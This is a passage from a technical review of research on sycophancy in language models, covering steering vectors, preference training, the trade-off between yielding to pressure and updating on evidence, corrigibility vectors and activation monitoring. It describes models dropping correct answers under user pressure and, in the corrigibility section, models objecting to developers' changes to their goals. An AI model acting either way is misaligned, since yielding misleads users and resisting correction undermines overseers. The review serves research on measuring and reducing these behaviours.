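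They steered only one of the two versions, so any push towards or away from breaking the moral rule would have looked like a change in sensitivity to the details. Strong negative steering reversed the effect of the details, which fits a push better than a lower evidence weight, because lowering the weight should only shrink the effect towards zero. Steering both versions equally and measuring the gap between their log-odds would be a fairer test.

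A different kind of setting appears in the work of Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*. They found a direction that controls how far a model falls back on the general frequency of each token:

> log-probability of a token = λ × log of its general frequency + contribution of the context + constant

The value of λ falls as the context becomes more informative, and lowering it artificially improved Llama 3.2 3B's results in school mathematics. λ is more general than a trait vector because this single number controls how much the model relies on a whole set of starting beliefs. But changing λ does not change the contribution of the context. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the log-odds of a token against one a hundred times rarer by 0.92 in any context, so the effect on any given pair of tokens is again a constant shift.

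Steering could change the weight given to evidence if its strength depended on the evidence. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that calculates the strength from the current activation. If that strength were k times the evidence E, the log-odds would become b + E + akE, and the evidence weight would rise from 1 to 1 + ak. However, the method learns its strengths by predicting text, so it isn't trained to change evidence weight. The best candidate among directions that already exist in models is still the one for choosing between context and memory, because steering Llama 3.1 8B towards memory made its answers respond less to stronger evidence.

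## Can a model be made to resist pressure without becoming rigid?

If steering mostly shifts a model's starting belief, it will tend to make the model more resistant to good evidence as well as to bare insistence. The useful goal is selectivity, where the model keeps correct answers when a user merely objects but still corrects wrong answers when it receives evidence. An experiment has to measure both behaviours to show that an intervention achieves this.

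*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures unsupported yielding and rational updating in two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of right answers the model then drops. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a short note supporting the right one. The rate of rational updating is the share of wrong answers it then corrects. One version presents the note as a reference, and another presents the same text as the user's personal view. The questions cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and places (PopQA), claims to judge as true or false (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA).

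| Average over the four question sets (%) | First answer right | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9 | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3 8B yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as the two Llama models but corrected nearly as many of its wrong answers, so a low rate of yielding does not require a low rate of correction.

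Some of these corrections are not clearly "rational". The notes for the algebra problems are complete worked solutions, so a model can copy the answer from them. On a true-or-false claim, changing a wrong answer always produces the right one, whatever the reason for the change. The yielding and updating rates also come from different questions, because a model can yield only if its first answer was right and update only if it was wrong. The model's starting beliefs are likely to differ between the two sets of questions.

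*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) avoids this last problem by applying evidence and pressure to the same proposition, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. Each of its 36 scenarios has four versions, which include a relevant fact, a stakeholder who pushes for the conclusion that fact supports, both, or neither. The effect of the fact can therefore be measured with the pressure held constant, and vice versa. When instructed to resist pressure, some models did not change their answers, while others moved away from what the stakeholder wanted. A test that only counts how often a model gives in would score both as resistance.

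### Training against pressure

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* then tried to reduce yielding with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. One version rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, one rewarded accepting evidence, and a joint version combined the two sets of pairs. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B changed on new questions. In the updating columns, the first result is for the reference note and the second is for the user's view.

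| Change in Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Yielding, trained against pressure | Updating, trained against pressure | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

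On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure prevented more good changes of mind than bad ones. On PopQA, training made the model both firmer and easier to correct. The form of the questions may explain the difference. A true-or-false claim has only one alternative answer, so a model can yield less by learning not to switch. An open question about a person or place lets the model learn a more specific rule, such as accepting a name from an informative passage but not from a bare guess.

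Across the four models, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but updating got worse in nine of those 12. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3 8B, the model yielded more often after training. Joint training helped but not reliably, avoiding a trade-off in nine of the 16 combinations. Fine-tuning the models to imitate the preferred replies gave a similar pattern.

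These counts somewhat overstate how regular the conflict is, because they treat any decline, however small, as a trade-off. The TruthfulQA test set has only 120 questions, and the 3.0-point fall in the table corresponds to about two of them. The losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are far too large to dismiss this way.

### Training models to accept persuasion as well

Joint training has a longer history. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. They generated several replies at each turn, which produced a tree of conversations, and scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and by how many right answers followed it later in the tree. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples of justified resistance and justified acceptance.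 They tested the models on new debates, half of which pushed a model from a right answer towards a wrong one, while the other half did the reverse.

| Correct responses (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answer pushed | Llama 3.1 8B: right answer pushed | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong answer pushed | Llama 3.1 70B: right answer pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained only to accept | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
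| Trained only to resist | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced training | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist made both models rigid, while balanced training improved their resistance without reducing their acceptance. When a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent. After balanced training, its accuracy stayed at about 73 per cent.

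Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the trained 8-billion-parameter model would switch answers, using six measures that included how confident each side sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative mattered, and these two measures alone predicted 95.9 per cent of its decisions. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it already found more plausible, which in the working formula is a reliance on its starting beliefs. This works well for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer it failed to produce, but the result gives no reason to expect the model to follow a good argument for an answer it finds implausible.

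A successor, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), ran into this limit. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on three-turn dialogues about academic questions and about choosing the safe response to a risky request. Appeals for right answers and appeals for wrong ones used the same techniques and opened with the same claim that the correct answer was something else.

| Answers changed after three appeals (%) | Academic: wrong answers corrected | Academic: right answers dropped | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers dropped |
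|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Trained only to resist | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Trained for both | 89.4 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 14.0 |

Training for both worked on safety questions, but on academic questions the model still dropped nearly three-quarters of its right answers. This may be because a model can often recognise which response is safe, but has little basis for telling a true answer from a false one when it got the academic question wrong to begin with and the appeals for each look alike.

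Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, compared both methods with their own on medical questions. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B kept 1.6 per cent of its correct diagnoses under three rounds of escalating pressure, such as a senior doctor's disagreement. Xiao, Tian and colleagues' method fine-tunes the model on dialogues in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, keeps to a correct diagnosis and explains why. It raised the figure to 99.8 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method and 11.2 per cent for Tan and colleagues'. The order reversed when the first answer was wrong and the model received valid clinical evidence. Tan and colleagues' method led to corrections in 98.0 per cent of these cases, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' in 78.4 per cent and the new one in 59.7 per cent.

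Xiao and colleagues' method scores 90.0 per cent overall, against 68.4 for Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method and 35.7 for the other comparison. But the trained models' first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, so the overall score weights firmness roughly three times as heavily as correction. Equal weighting would cut the lead over Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method from 22 points to about 10. Without a correction rate for the untrained model, we also can't tell how much the new training reduced openness.

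There is a case for weighting firmness by accuracy, because a model that is usually right has more to lose from changing its mind. Lee works this out for a bare challenge that contains no evidence. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers the model drops and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

> change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge raises accuracy whenever a, the share of first answers that are right, is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. On the science questions of ARC, with room for a full reply, this break-even point was 93.2 per cent for Qwen3 4B. Its first answers were right 85.9 per cent of the time, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 3.9 points. OLMo-2 7B had a break-even point of 74.2 per cent and was right 76.6 per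 cent of the time, so its accuracy fell slightly. A model with the same rates of yielding and correction on two tests can therefore gain accuracy on the harder one and lose it on the easier one.

### Why the two behaviours are hard to pull apart

Yielding and updating might be hard to separate because they use the same parts of the model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* looks for shared parts in three steps, beginning with attribution, a fast approximation to patching. The researchers measured the model's preference as the log of the probability of the right answer divided by that of a wrong one. They then scored every attention head and every neuron in the MLP blocks:

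> score = average of (value with the user's message − value without it) × (change in preference per unit of that value)

A component scores highly if the message changes it a lot and the preference is sensitive to it. Components were ranked separately for pressure and for evidence, regardless of whether the effect was positive or negative.

The second step, cross-patching, checks that the top components matter. The researchers ran the model without the user's message and replaced the values of these components with those from the run that included it. Replacing 5,000 components reproduced 63 to 85 per cent of the message's effect on PopQA, while replacing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

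The two rankings overlapped heavily. On TruthfulQA, they shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads, depending on the model. Across all four question sets, they shared 38 to 90 per cent of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 80 per cent of their top 5,000. Random selection would give an overlap of less than 0.03 per cent for the top 50 and 1 to 2 per cent for the top 5,000.

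The third step compares the yielding direction with the updating direction. The yielding direction is the average activation with the pressure message minus the average without it, and the updating direction is the same difference for the evidence note. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over the layers, was positive in all 16 combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.40 to 0.84.

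This shows that the two kinds of message affect many of the same components, but much of the overlap could have simple causes. Both comparisons are between a conversation with a second user message and one without, so any component that reacts to a second message will appear in both. Neurons that turn the model's state into the words of an answer will also appear in both, and in three of the four models the top neurons were most common in the final layer. Comparing the overlap with random selection is therefore too weak a test. A message such as "Please repeat your answer" would be a better control.

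The directions have the same weakness, and they also average over all the relevant conversations, including those in which the model didn't change its answer. Suppose that any second message shifts the activations by a vector s, and that pressure and evidence add vectors p and e of equal length, all three perpendicular. Then:

> cosine = |s|² ÷ (|s|² + |p|²)

The cosine reaches 0.6 when s is only 1.2 times as long as p, even if pressure and evidence have nothing else in common. Lee's study gives another reason for caution. It found a cosine of 0.785 between the directions for dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones, but Lee withdrew the result because shuffling the labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

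### Steering one without the other

If the two directions share a component, removing it might make steering more selective. The researchers tried this on TruthfulQA by subtracting from each direction its component along the other (orthogonalisation). They called a steering set-up selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved for both kinds of note. Orthogonalisation increased the number of selective set-ups from 5 to 10 out of 36.

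Even this modest gain is fragile, because the test has few questions. In seven of the ten selective set-ups, at least one of the required improvements in updating amounts to a single question. The other three steer attention heads in Gemma 3 4B, and two of them were already selective before orthogonalisation. Gemma's best result used the original directions. It lowered yielding by 10.3 points (four fewer right answers dropped) and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points (five and eight more wrong answers corrected).

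There is also a mathematical reason why orthogonalisation could not help much when steering used both directions at once. Let y and u be the yielding and updating directions, each of length 1, with cosine c. Subtracting the new yielding direction from the new updating direction gives:

> (u − c·y) − (y − c·u) = (1 + c)(u − y)

This points the same way as u − y, the combination before orthogonalisation, and differs only in strength. If the directions have different lengths, the result differs somewhat. One of the 12 joint set-ups was selective before orthogonalisation, and one was selective afterwards.

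Lee's attempts at selective steering did no better. With a direction for holding firm added, Qwen3 4B abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1 per cent, but it corrected only 1.5 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 13.8 per cent. Removing the part that this direction shares with the direction for correcting wrong answers produced the same trade-off. The model had to answer without reasoning in these tests, so they show the least favourable case.

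Another option is to steer only when the model is probably right. Lee did this with a classifier that predicted whether the model's first answer was correct (AUROC 0.81). Using the classifier added at most 0.4 points of accuracy in Qwen3 4B, whereas a perfect classifier would have added 6.9. In Qwen3 8B, the corresponding gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points. How well this approach works depends on how accurately a classifier can predict whether the model is correct, which is a different problem from finding a direction for firmness.

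### Readable but not writable

Buchan's dual-stance evaluation, which presents both sides of every topic, approaches selectivity through agreement. Steering Llama 3 8B towards disagreement greatly reduced its sycophantic agreement, but also made it affirm true statements less often. Testing only the false side would have hidden this cost, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat in the first place. (Kelkar and colleagues' 16-claim check of their role vectors looked for a similar cost.)

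The lower of a topic's two agreement rates is a simple measure of how much the model agrees with everyone. It predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original 25 topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

Buchan then asked whether the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement internally. For each kind, the analysis found the subspace formed by the ten directions along which the layer 8 activations varied most. The similarity between the two subspaces was 0.15 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same data. Yet the steering direction lay about equally in both, with 31 per cent of its squared length in one and 33 per cent in the other. Buchan describes the distinction as readable but not writable, because someone inspecting the activations could tell the two kinds of agreement apart, but adding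 this direction could not change one without changing the other.

The evidence for "readable" is weaker than it appears. Buchan recorded activations before the model began its reply, and repeated trials of a prompt differed only in the words sampled afterwards, so they should all have had the same activation. The 54 activations for agreement with true statements came from six prompts, and the 149 for sycophantic agreement came from 14. Six points vary in at most five dimensions around their average, so a ten-dimensional subspace for them is partly arbitrary. The two groups of prompts also cover different topics, such as vaccines in one and tea in the other. The random divisions mixed these topics, so the lower similarity between the two groups may reflect subject matter. A fairer comparison would have kept each topic whole when dividing the data at random.

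The "not writable" finding applies only to this way of steering. Buchan built the direction by pooling both kinds of agreement, so it unsurprisingly favours neither. A direction built from the difference between them might work better, and Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic and genuine agreement separately on simple facts. Buchan suggests two explanations for the failure, which further steering experiments could distinguish. If individual attention heads carry the distinction and adding their outputs together blurs it, steering those heads should be selective. If the distinction emerges only as the model writes its reply, steering heads at a single layer should also fail.

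The damage from steering also depends on the prompt. The original prompts cast the model as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with the opinions only 5 per cent of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. But steering at half the original strength lowered its agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent, compared with a fall of about 3 points in the casual chat. These figures come from only three topics with ten replies each, but they show that a vector tuned in one kind of conversation can do more harm in another.

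### A readiness to revise, or a way of changing answers?

Two accounts could explain why yielding to pressure and updating on evidence often change together. A model might have a general readiness to revise its answers, which governs how far any new input moves it. That would be a second-order disposition in the full sense. Alternatively, pressure and evidence might act through separate processes, each with its own weight, that share a mechanism for replacing one answer with another. Damaging that mechanism would make the model rigid, even though the model has no general readiness to revise.

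*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* makes the best case that models defer to users out of a general readiness to accept suggestions. It tested models with suggested answers, half of which corrected mistakes, and attributed each one to either the user or a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the suggestions attributed to users and 27 per cent of those attributed to trustworthy sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the corrections. Models followed users' false claims about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, so a wish to please does not seem to explain the deference.

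The researchers also zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. This reduced sycophancy and left other abilities largely intact, but it weakened several kinds of updating, including updating in response to corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not considered updating when they chose the weights, so sycophancy and updating must share some of them.

However, both accounts predict this result, because removing machinery needed for any change of answer would also weaken every kind of updating. The difference between Opus and Sonnet could also come from stronger starting beliefs in Opus. A single readiness to change answers does not easily explain why Qwen3 8B yielded so much less than Llama 3.1 8B while updating almost as much.

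Lee tested the idea of a common tendency more directly by training a probe only on wrong first answers, to distinguish those the model would correct after a bare challenge from those it would keep. Lee then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would drop. With short replies, this worked in all three models tested, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, and the probe added information beyond the model's confidence. With full replies, the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.60, and the probe added no information. The activations were the same in both cases because they came from before the reply, so any common tendency they contained stopped predicting the outcome once the model had room to reason. The test does not compare pressure with evidence, because the model corrected wrong answers and dropped right ones in response to the same challenge.

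Research on circuits suggests that models yield to pressure through components they also use for other purposes, including justified changes of mind. Sun and colleagues made models resist misleading appeals by applying a rank-2 correction to certain decision heads. Those heads also carry justified changes of mind in Llama and Gemma. Chen and colleagues found later heads in Llama 3.1 8B that, unlike some of the earlier heads, respond to swapped option letters as well as to users' opinions.

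Researchers could apply a control like the swapped letters to the components that yielding and updating share. If those components also drive the change in the model's answer when someone edits a question so that a different answer becomes correct, they are general-purpose. By contrast, a readiness to revise should be detectable before the user's second message. Among answers the model initially believes equally strongly, it should predict how far both pressure and evidence will move the model. Changing it should alter how much weight the model gives evidence without altering its starting belief. Guo and Cui's scenarios would suit this experiment if each included facts of several known strengths.

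If a model has a single general readiness to change its answer, reducing it would always stop the model from accepting some justified corrections. If the model instead has separate processes that combine only when it selects an answer, a selective intervention could act before that point, for instance on the early heads that respond to a user's opinion but not to swapped letters.

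## How reliably does steering along these directions work?

A selective intervention is of little use if it works on some questions and has the opposite effect on others. Early steering papers mostly reported average effects, which can hide these reversals. For example, if steering raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 3 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still an increase of 1.

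### Averages that hid failures

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at questions one by one. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality, opinions or goals. For each set they built a direction with Panickssery and colleagues' method, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They then varied the multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the model's preference for the option that shows the trait:

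> steerability = slope of the log-odds of the trait's option, plotted against the multiplier

This slope is the constant a in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. It varied widely between questions within every set, whereas it would be the same for every question if the log-odds were exactly linear in the activations. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, so steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose it on those questions. A constant shift can describe the average effect over such questions, but not the effect on each one.

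Part of the variation came from the labels on the options. Tan and colleagues had randomised these so that the option showing the trait was A as often as B, but steering still moved the model further when that option had one label rather than the other. The label therefore changed the slope itself, unlike a general bias towards B, which changes the log-odds before any steering and which a researcher can measure and subtract. The labels explained much of the variation in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

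More encouragingly, when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the sets that had steered well before usually still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the effects were smaller on average. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show. The same sets also tended to steer well in both models (correlation 0.77), which suggests that reliability depends more on the trait and its questions than on the model.

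### Why some traits steer better than others

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the model's activations. They used 36 of the same sets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat, and built each vector from 250 pairs of answers. On new questions, steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent in individual sets.

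They found two properties of the training activations that predicted success. One was agreement between the pairs. Vectors worked better when the differences between the two activations in each pair, which the method averages, pointed in similar directions. The other was how well the two kinds of answer separate along the vector:

> d′ = gap between the two group averages ÷ typical spread within a group

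Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer master's thesis on the same experiments, shows how large the disagreement between pairs can be. In the most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because differences pointing in conflicting directions had cancelled out in the average. If all the differences in a set have the same length, then:

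> average cosine between a difference and the vector = length of the vector ÷ length of a difference

The cosine is therefore about 0.5 in the best sets and below 0.25 in the worst. For a large set, the average cosine between two of the differences is roughly the square of this, or about 0.25 in the best sets and below 0.06 in the worst. In the worst sets, two questions that supposedly tested the same trait changed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, so no single vector could match both.

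High agreement between pairs does not guarantee good steering. Braun also built vectors from prompts that contained an instruction to show the trait or to avoid it. The differences then agreed much more closely, and for most sets ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, but these vectors steered no more reliably. A likely reason is that every pair now contained the same contrast between two instructions, which could make the differences similar even if the trait itself was not represented consistently. Agreement is a useful guide when comparing traits with the same kind of prompt, but a researcher cannot make a vector reliable just by choosing prompts that increase agreement. Braun also stresses that the results are correlations and may have a common cause.

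The thesis also reports that ordinary classifiers could completely separate the two kinds of answer even in poorly steerable sets. This is weak evidence that the model represents those traits clearly in a direction that the average misses, because Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations that had trained the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so even randomly labelled groups would almost certainly have separated.

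Openness is one of the 36 traits, and its questions test whether the model would endorse statements about new experiences and ideas. Even a perfectly reliable vector would therefore change only the model's self-reported openness. The overall failure rate is also a poor estimate for openness or any other single trait, because failure rates vary so much between sets.

### A study that found no link

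Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict Braun's findings. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, and GPT-4.1 scored its written replies for trait strength, coherence and relevance. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict trait strength (correlation −0.045).

| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
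| Behaviours | 36 traits, opinions and attitudes to goals | 50, including personality traits, pirates and capital letters |
| Predictor | Agreement between pairs; gap divided by spread | Gap alone |
| Outcome | Change in the log-odds of an answer | Amount of the trait in written replies |
| Multiplier | 1 in most tests | 1 to 20 |

The choice of model probably matters least, since Tan and colleagues found that much the same traits steer well in different models. The predictors also differ, because d′ divides the gap between the group averages by the spread, while the gap alone leaves out the spread. A gap of 4 with a spread of 4 gives a d′ of 1, while a gap of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap is also the length of the steering vector. In Braun's data the least steerable sets had the shortest vectors relative to their differences,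 so the gap alone would probably have predicted success there too. Bas and Novak also describe their gap inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. The second would be a property of the example texts and might have little to do with the model's internal geometry.

The outcomes are not comparable either. Braun measured the change that steering caused, while Bas and Novak correlated the gap with the final amount of the trait. A model that is already agreeable can score highly for agreeableness even if steering adds nothing.

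The range of steering strengths tested may matter most. Bas and Novak found that the trait's expression rose at low multipliers, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Braun's tests stayed at the low end. If expression peaks when the multiplier times the vector's length reaches 10, for example, it peaks at a multiplier of 10 for a vector of length 1 and at a multiplier of 2 for a vector of length 5. At a multiplier of 8, expression is still rising with the shorter vector but is well past its peak with the longer one. A larger gap can therefore fail to raise a score averaged over strengths like these, even though it makes each unit of steering more powerful.

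The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Bas and Novak give good reason not to choose a trait or a steering strength by the raw gap, but they tested neither d′ nor the agreement between pairs, and Braun did not test written replies. A fair comparison would require calculating all three measures for the same vectors, then checking which predicts the change in written replies at each vector's best strength.

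The studies consistently show that steering works better with vectors built from more examples. Bas and Novak found that such vectors tolerated stronger steering, even though the raw gap, meaning the length of the vector, shrank as they added examples. The gap shrinks because unrelated differences partly cancel when averaged. If ten differences of equal length are all perpendicular, and so have nothing in common, their average is still about a third as long as each one. With 200 differences, it is only 7 per cent as long. A long vector built from a few examples may therefore be mostly noise.

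Bas and Novak found that steering brought out traits near persuadability more strongly than prompting did. Personality traits, which include openness and agreeableness, had an average trait score of 90.8 with steering, compared with 87.9 when Llama was simply told to adopt the trait. Sycophancy was among the behaviours for which steering improved most on prompting. This comparison put personality traits well above personas such as pirates, but an earlier test of different steering strengths had ranked them below, and the two rankings are hard to reconcile. Across all behaviours, steering also cut the average relevance of replies to 44 out of 100, from about 80 with prompting, so a reply can express a trait strongly and still fail to answer the question.

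### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the trait in the early steering datasets closest to low rigidity. In a typical question, developers propose replacing the model's core goal with an equally helpful and equally dangerous one. The model can answer that it would prefer to adopt the new goal or that it objects. Other sets contain questions about changing to a safer or more dangerous goal.

Tan and colleagues found that the vector for neutral changes was one of the better ones. Its median steerability was high, and the questions clustered around that median, whereas the questions for some other traits split into two groups that responded differently. These results fit the large average effect Panickssery and colleagues had reported. But steerability still varied a lot from question to question, and it was higher when the corrigible option was labelled B.

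These tests measured the choice between two labelled options, not written replies. Tan and colleagues defend this format by citing earlier work, including Panickssery and colleagues' paper, which found that shifts in multiple-choice answers generally correlate with shifts in free text. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun checked whether this holds for corrigibility, and Braun names free text as an understudied area. Bas and Novak's relevance scores show one way that success on a multiple-choice test could fail to carry over. A steered model may go off topic in free text, but it can't when it can only answer A or B.

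Even a reliable corrigibility vector might leave persuadability unchanged, since a model could readily consent to a new goal while refusing to give up a false belief about geography. To test whether the traits are connected, researchers could steer along this vector and measure how often the model yields to unsupported claims and how well it updates on good evidence. A simpler check would be to build the vector from examples of neutral changes to the model and test it on dangerous ones. If steering made the model accept both, the vector would represent a broad willingness to be changed rather than good judgement about which changes to accept.

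### Recovering in mid-answer

Free text also gives a model time to undo the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML, 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks. While each model wrote, they boosted a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the steering was still on.

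McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, and count a case only if the model openly starts again and its last attempt is better than its first. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8 per cent of replies. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2 with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Size may explain the difference, but Llama 3.3 70B also differs from the others in architecture or training.

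They then found 26 features that responded differently to correctly matched questions and answers than to mismatched ones. Setting these features to zero lowered Llama 3.3 70B's recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random features did not lower it. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them.

At 3.8 per cent, this is a minor source of unreliability, although the count excludes cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8 per cent. A vector's effect on the first few words may therefore overstate its effect on the whole reply, and a test that scores only the answer letter cannot detect this. It is unclear whether models recover from sycophancy steering in the same way. Text about body positions is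 obviously out of place in an explanation of probability, but a reply that wrongly agrees with the user stays on the subject.

### How hard each model can be pushed

A steering vector is useful only if there is a range of strengths that changes the model's behavior without ruining the text. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) measured this range for sycophancy in four models. Their questions came with stored "memories" of what the user had said earlier, some of them false beliefs or irrelevant preferences. They built a direction from 100 pairs of sycophantic and truthful answers, scaled it to length 1, and added it around layer 20 at nine strengths from −6 to 30. They treated a strength as unusable if more than a fifth of the replies were degenerate (for example, just repetition).

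| | Usable strengths | Strengths that failed | Rise in sycophancy on factual questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6; 6 and above | 21, at strength 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5, and 6 in some conditions | −6; 20 and above | 6 or less, at strength 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | None | 18, at strength 28 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | None | 38, at strength 28 |

A strength that is safe in one model can destroy another's output. This does not mean that Qwen is ten times as robust as Mistral, because the same strength is a smaller push in a model whose activations are longer. Dividing the strength by the typical length of each model's activations would make the ranges easier to compare. The range also depends on where the researcher steers. At the strengths in the last column, steering at layer 16 or earlier made nearly every reply degenerate in all four models.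 (The choice between attention heads and the residual stream matters too, as Genadi and colleagues found.)

The figures in the last column come from 60 questions and a single AI judge. In the main experiment, steering towards sycophancy had a significant effect in Phi and Mistral by all three judges' scores, in Qwen by two judges' scores, and in Llama by none. Baez and colleagues had changed Llama 3.1 8B's factual sycophancy by 22 points with a different direction, so the failure in Llama is specific to this vector and set-up.

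Steering to reduce sycophancy did not clearly work in any of the models. In 600 comparisons with the unsteered models, none showed a significant reduction after correction for the number of tests, and two showed significant increases. The most promising result was in Llama 3.1 8B, where sycophancy fell from 35.8 to 31.3 per cent at a strength of −1.5 when a separate filter had already screened the memories, but with about 150 questions, that could be chance. Sharma and colleagues also did not test a random direction or agreement with true statements, so even a real reduction might have come with the side effect that Buchan found.

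Some of these tests could hardly have detected an effect. When a memory contradicted the evidence in the prompt, Qwen, Phi and Mistral followed the memory at least 96 per cent of the time. At rates that high, even a real shift in log-odds would barely change the percentage. Kelkar and colleagues reduced agreement by 9 and 21 points by subtracting a sycophancy vector, but they used larger models and questions with two fixed answers. Nobody has run both kinds of test with the same vector and model, so the difference in results could come from the format, the models or the vectors.

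The filter worked better than the steering. A separate language model kept, rewrote or dropped each memory before it reached the main model. Without any steering, this lowered sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

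## Are these directions stable enough to monitor a model with?

A direction that steers a model unreliably might still be useful for monitoring it. Someone running a model could record how far its activations lie along a sycophancy direction and investigate whenever the value rises. This only works if the value keeps tracking sycophancy, which it could stop doing as a conversation grows longer, after further training, or when users bring up topics the researcher never tested. A direction might remain reliable under some of these changes but not others.

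### Persona vectors as gauges

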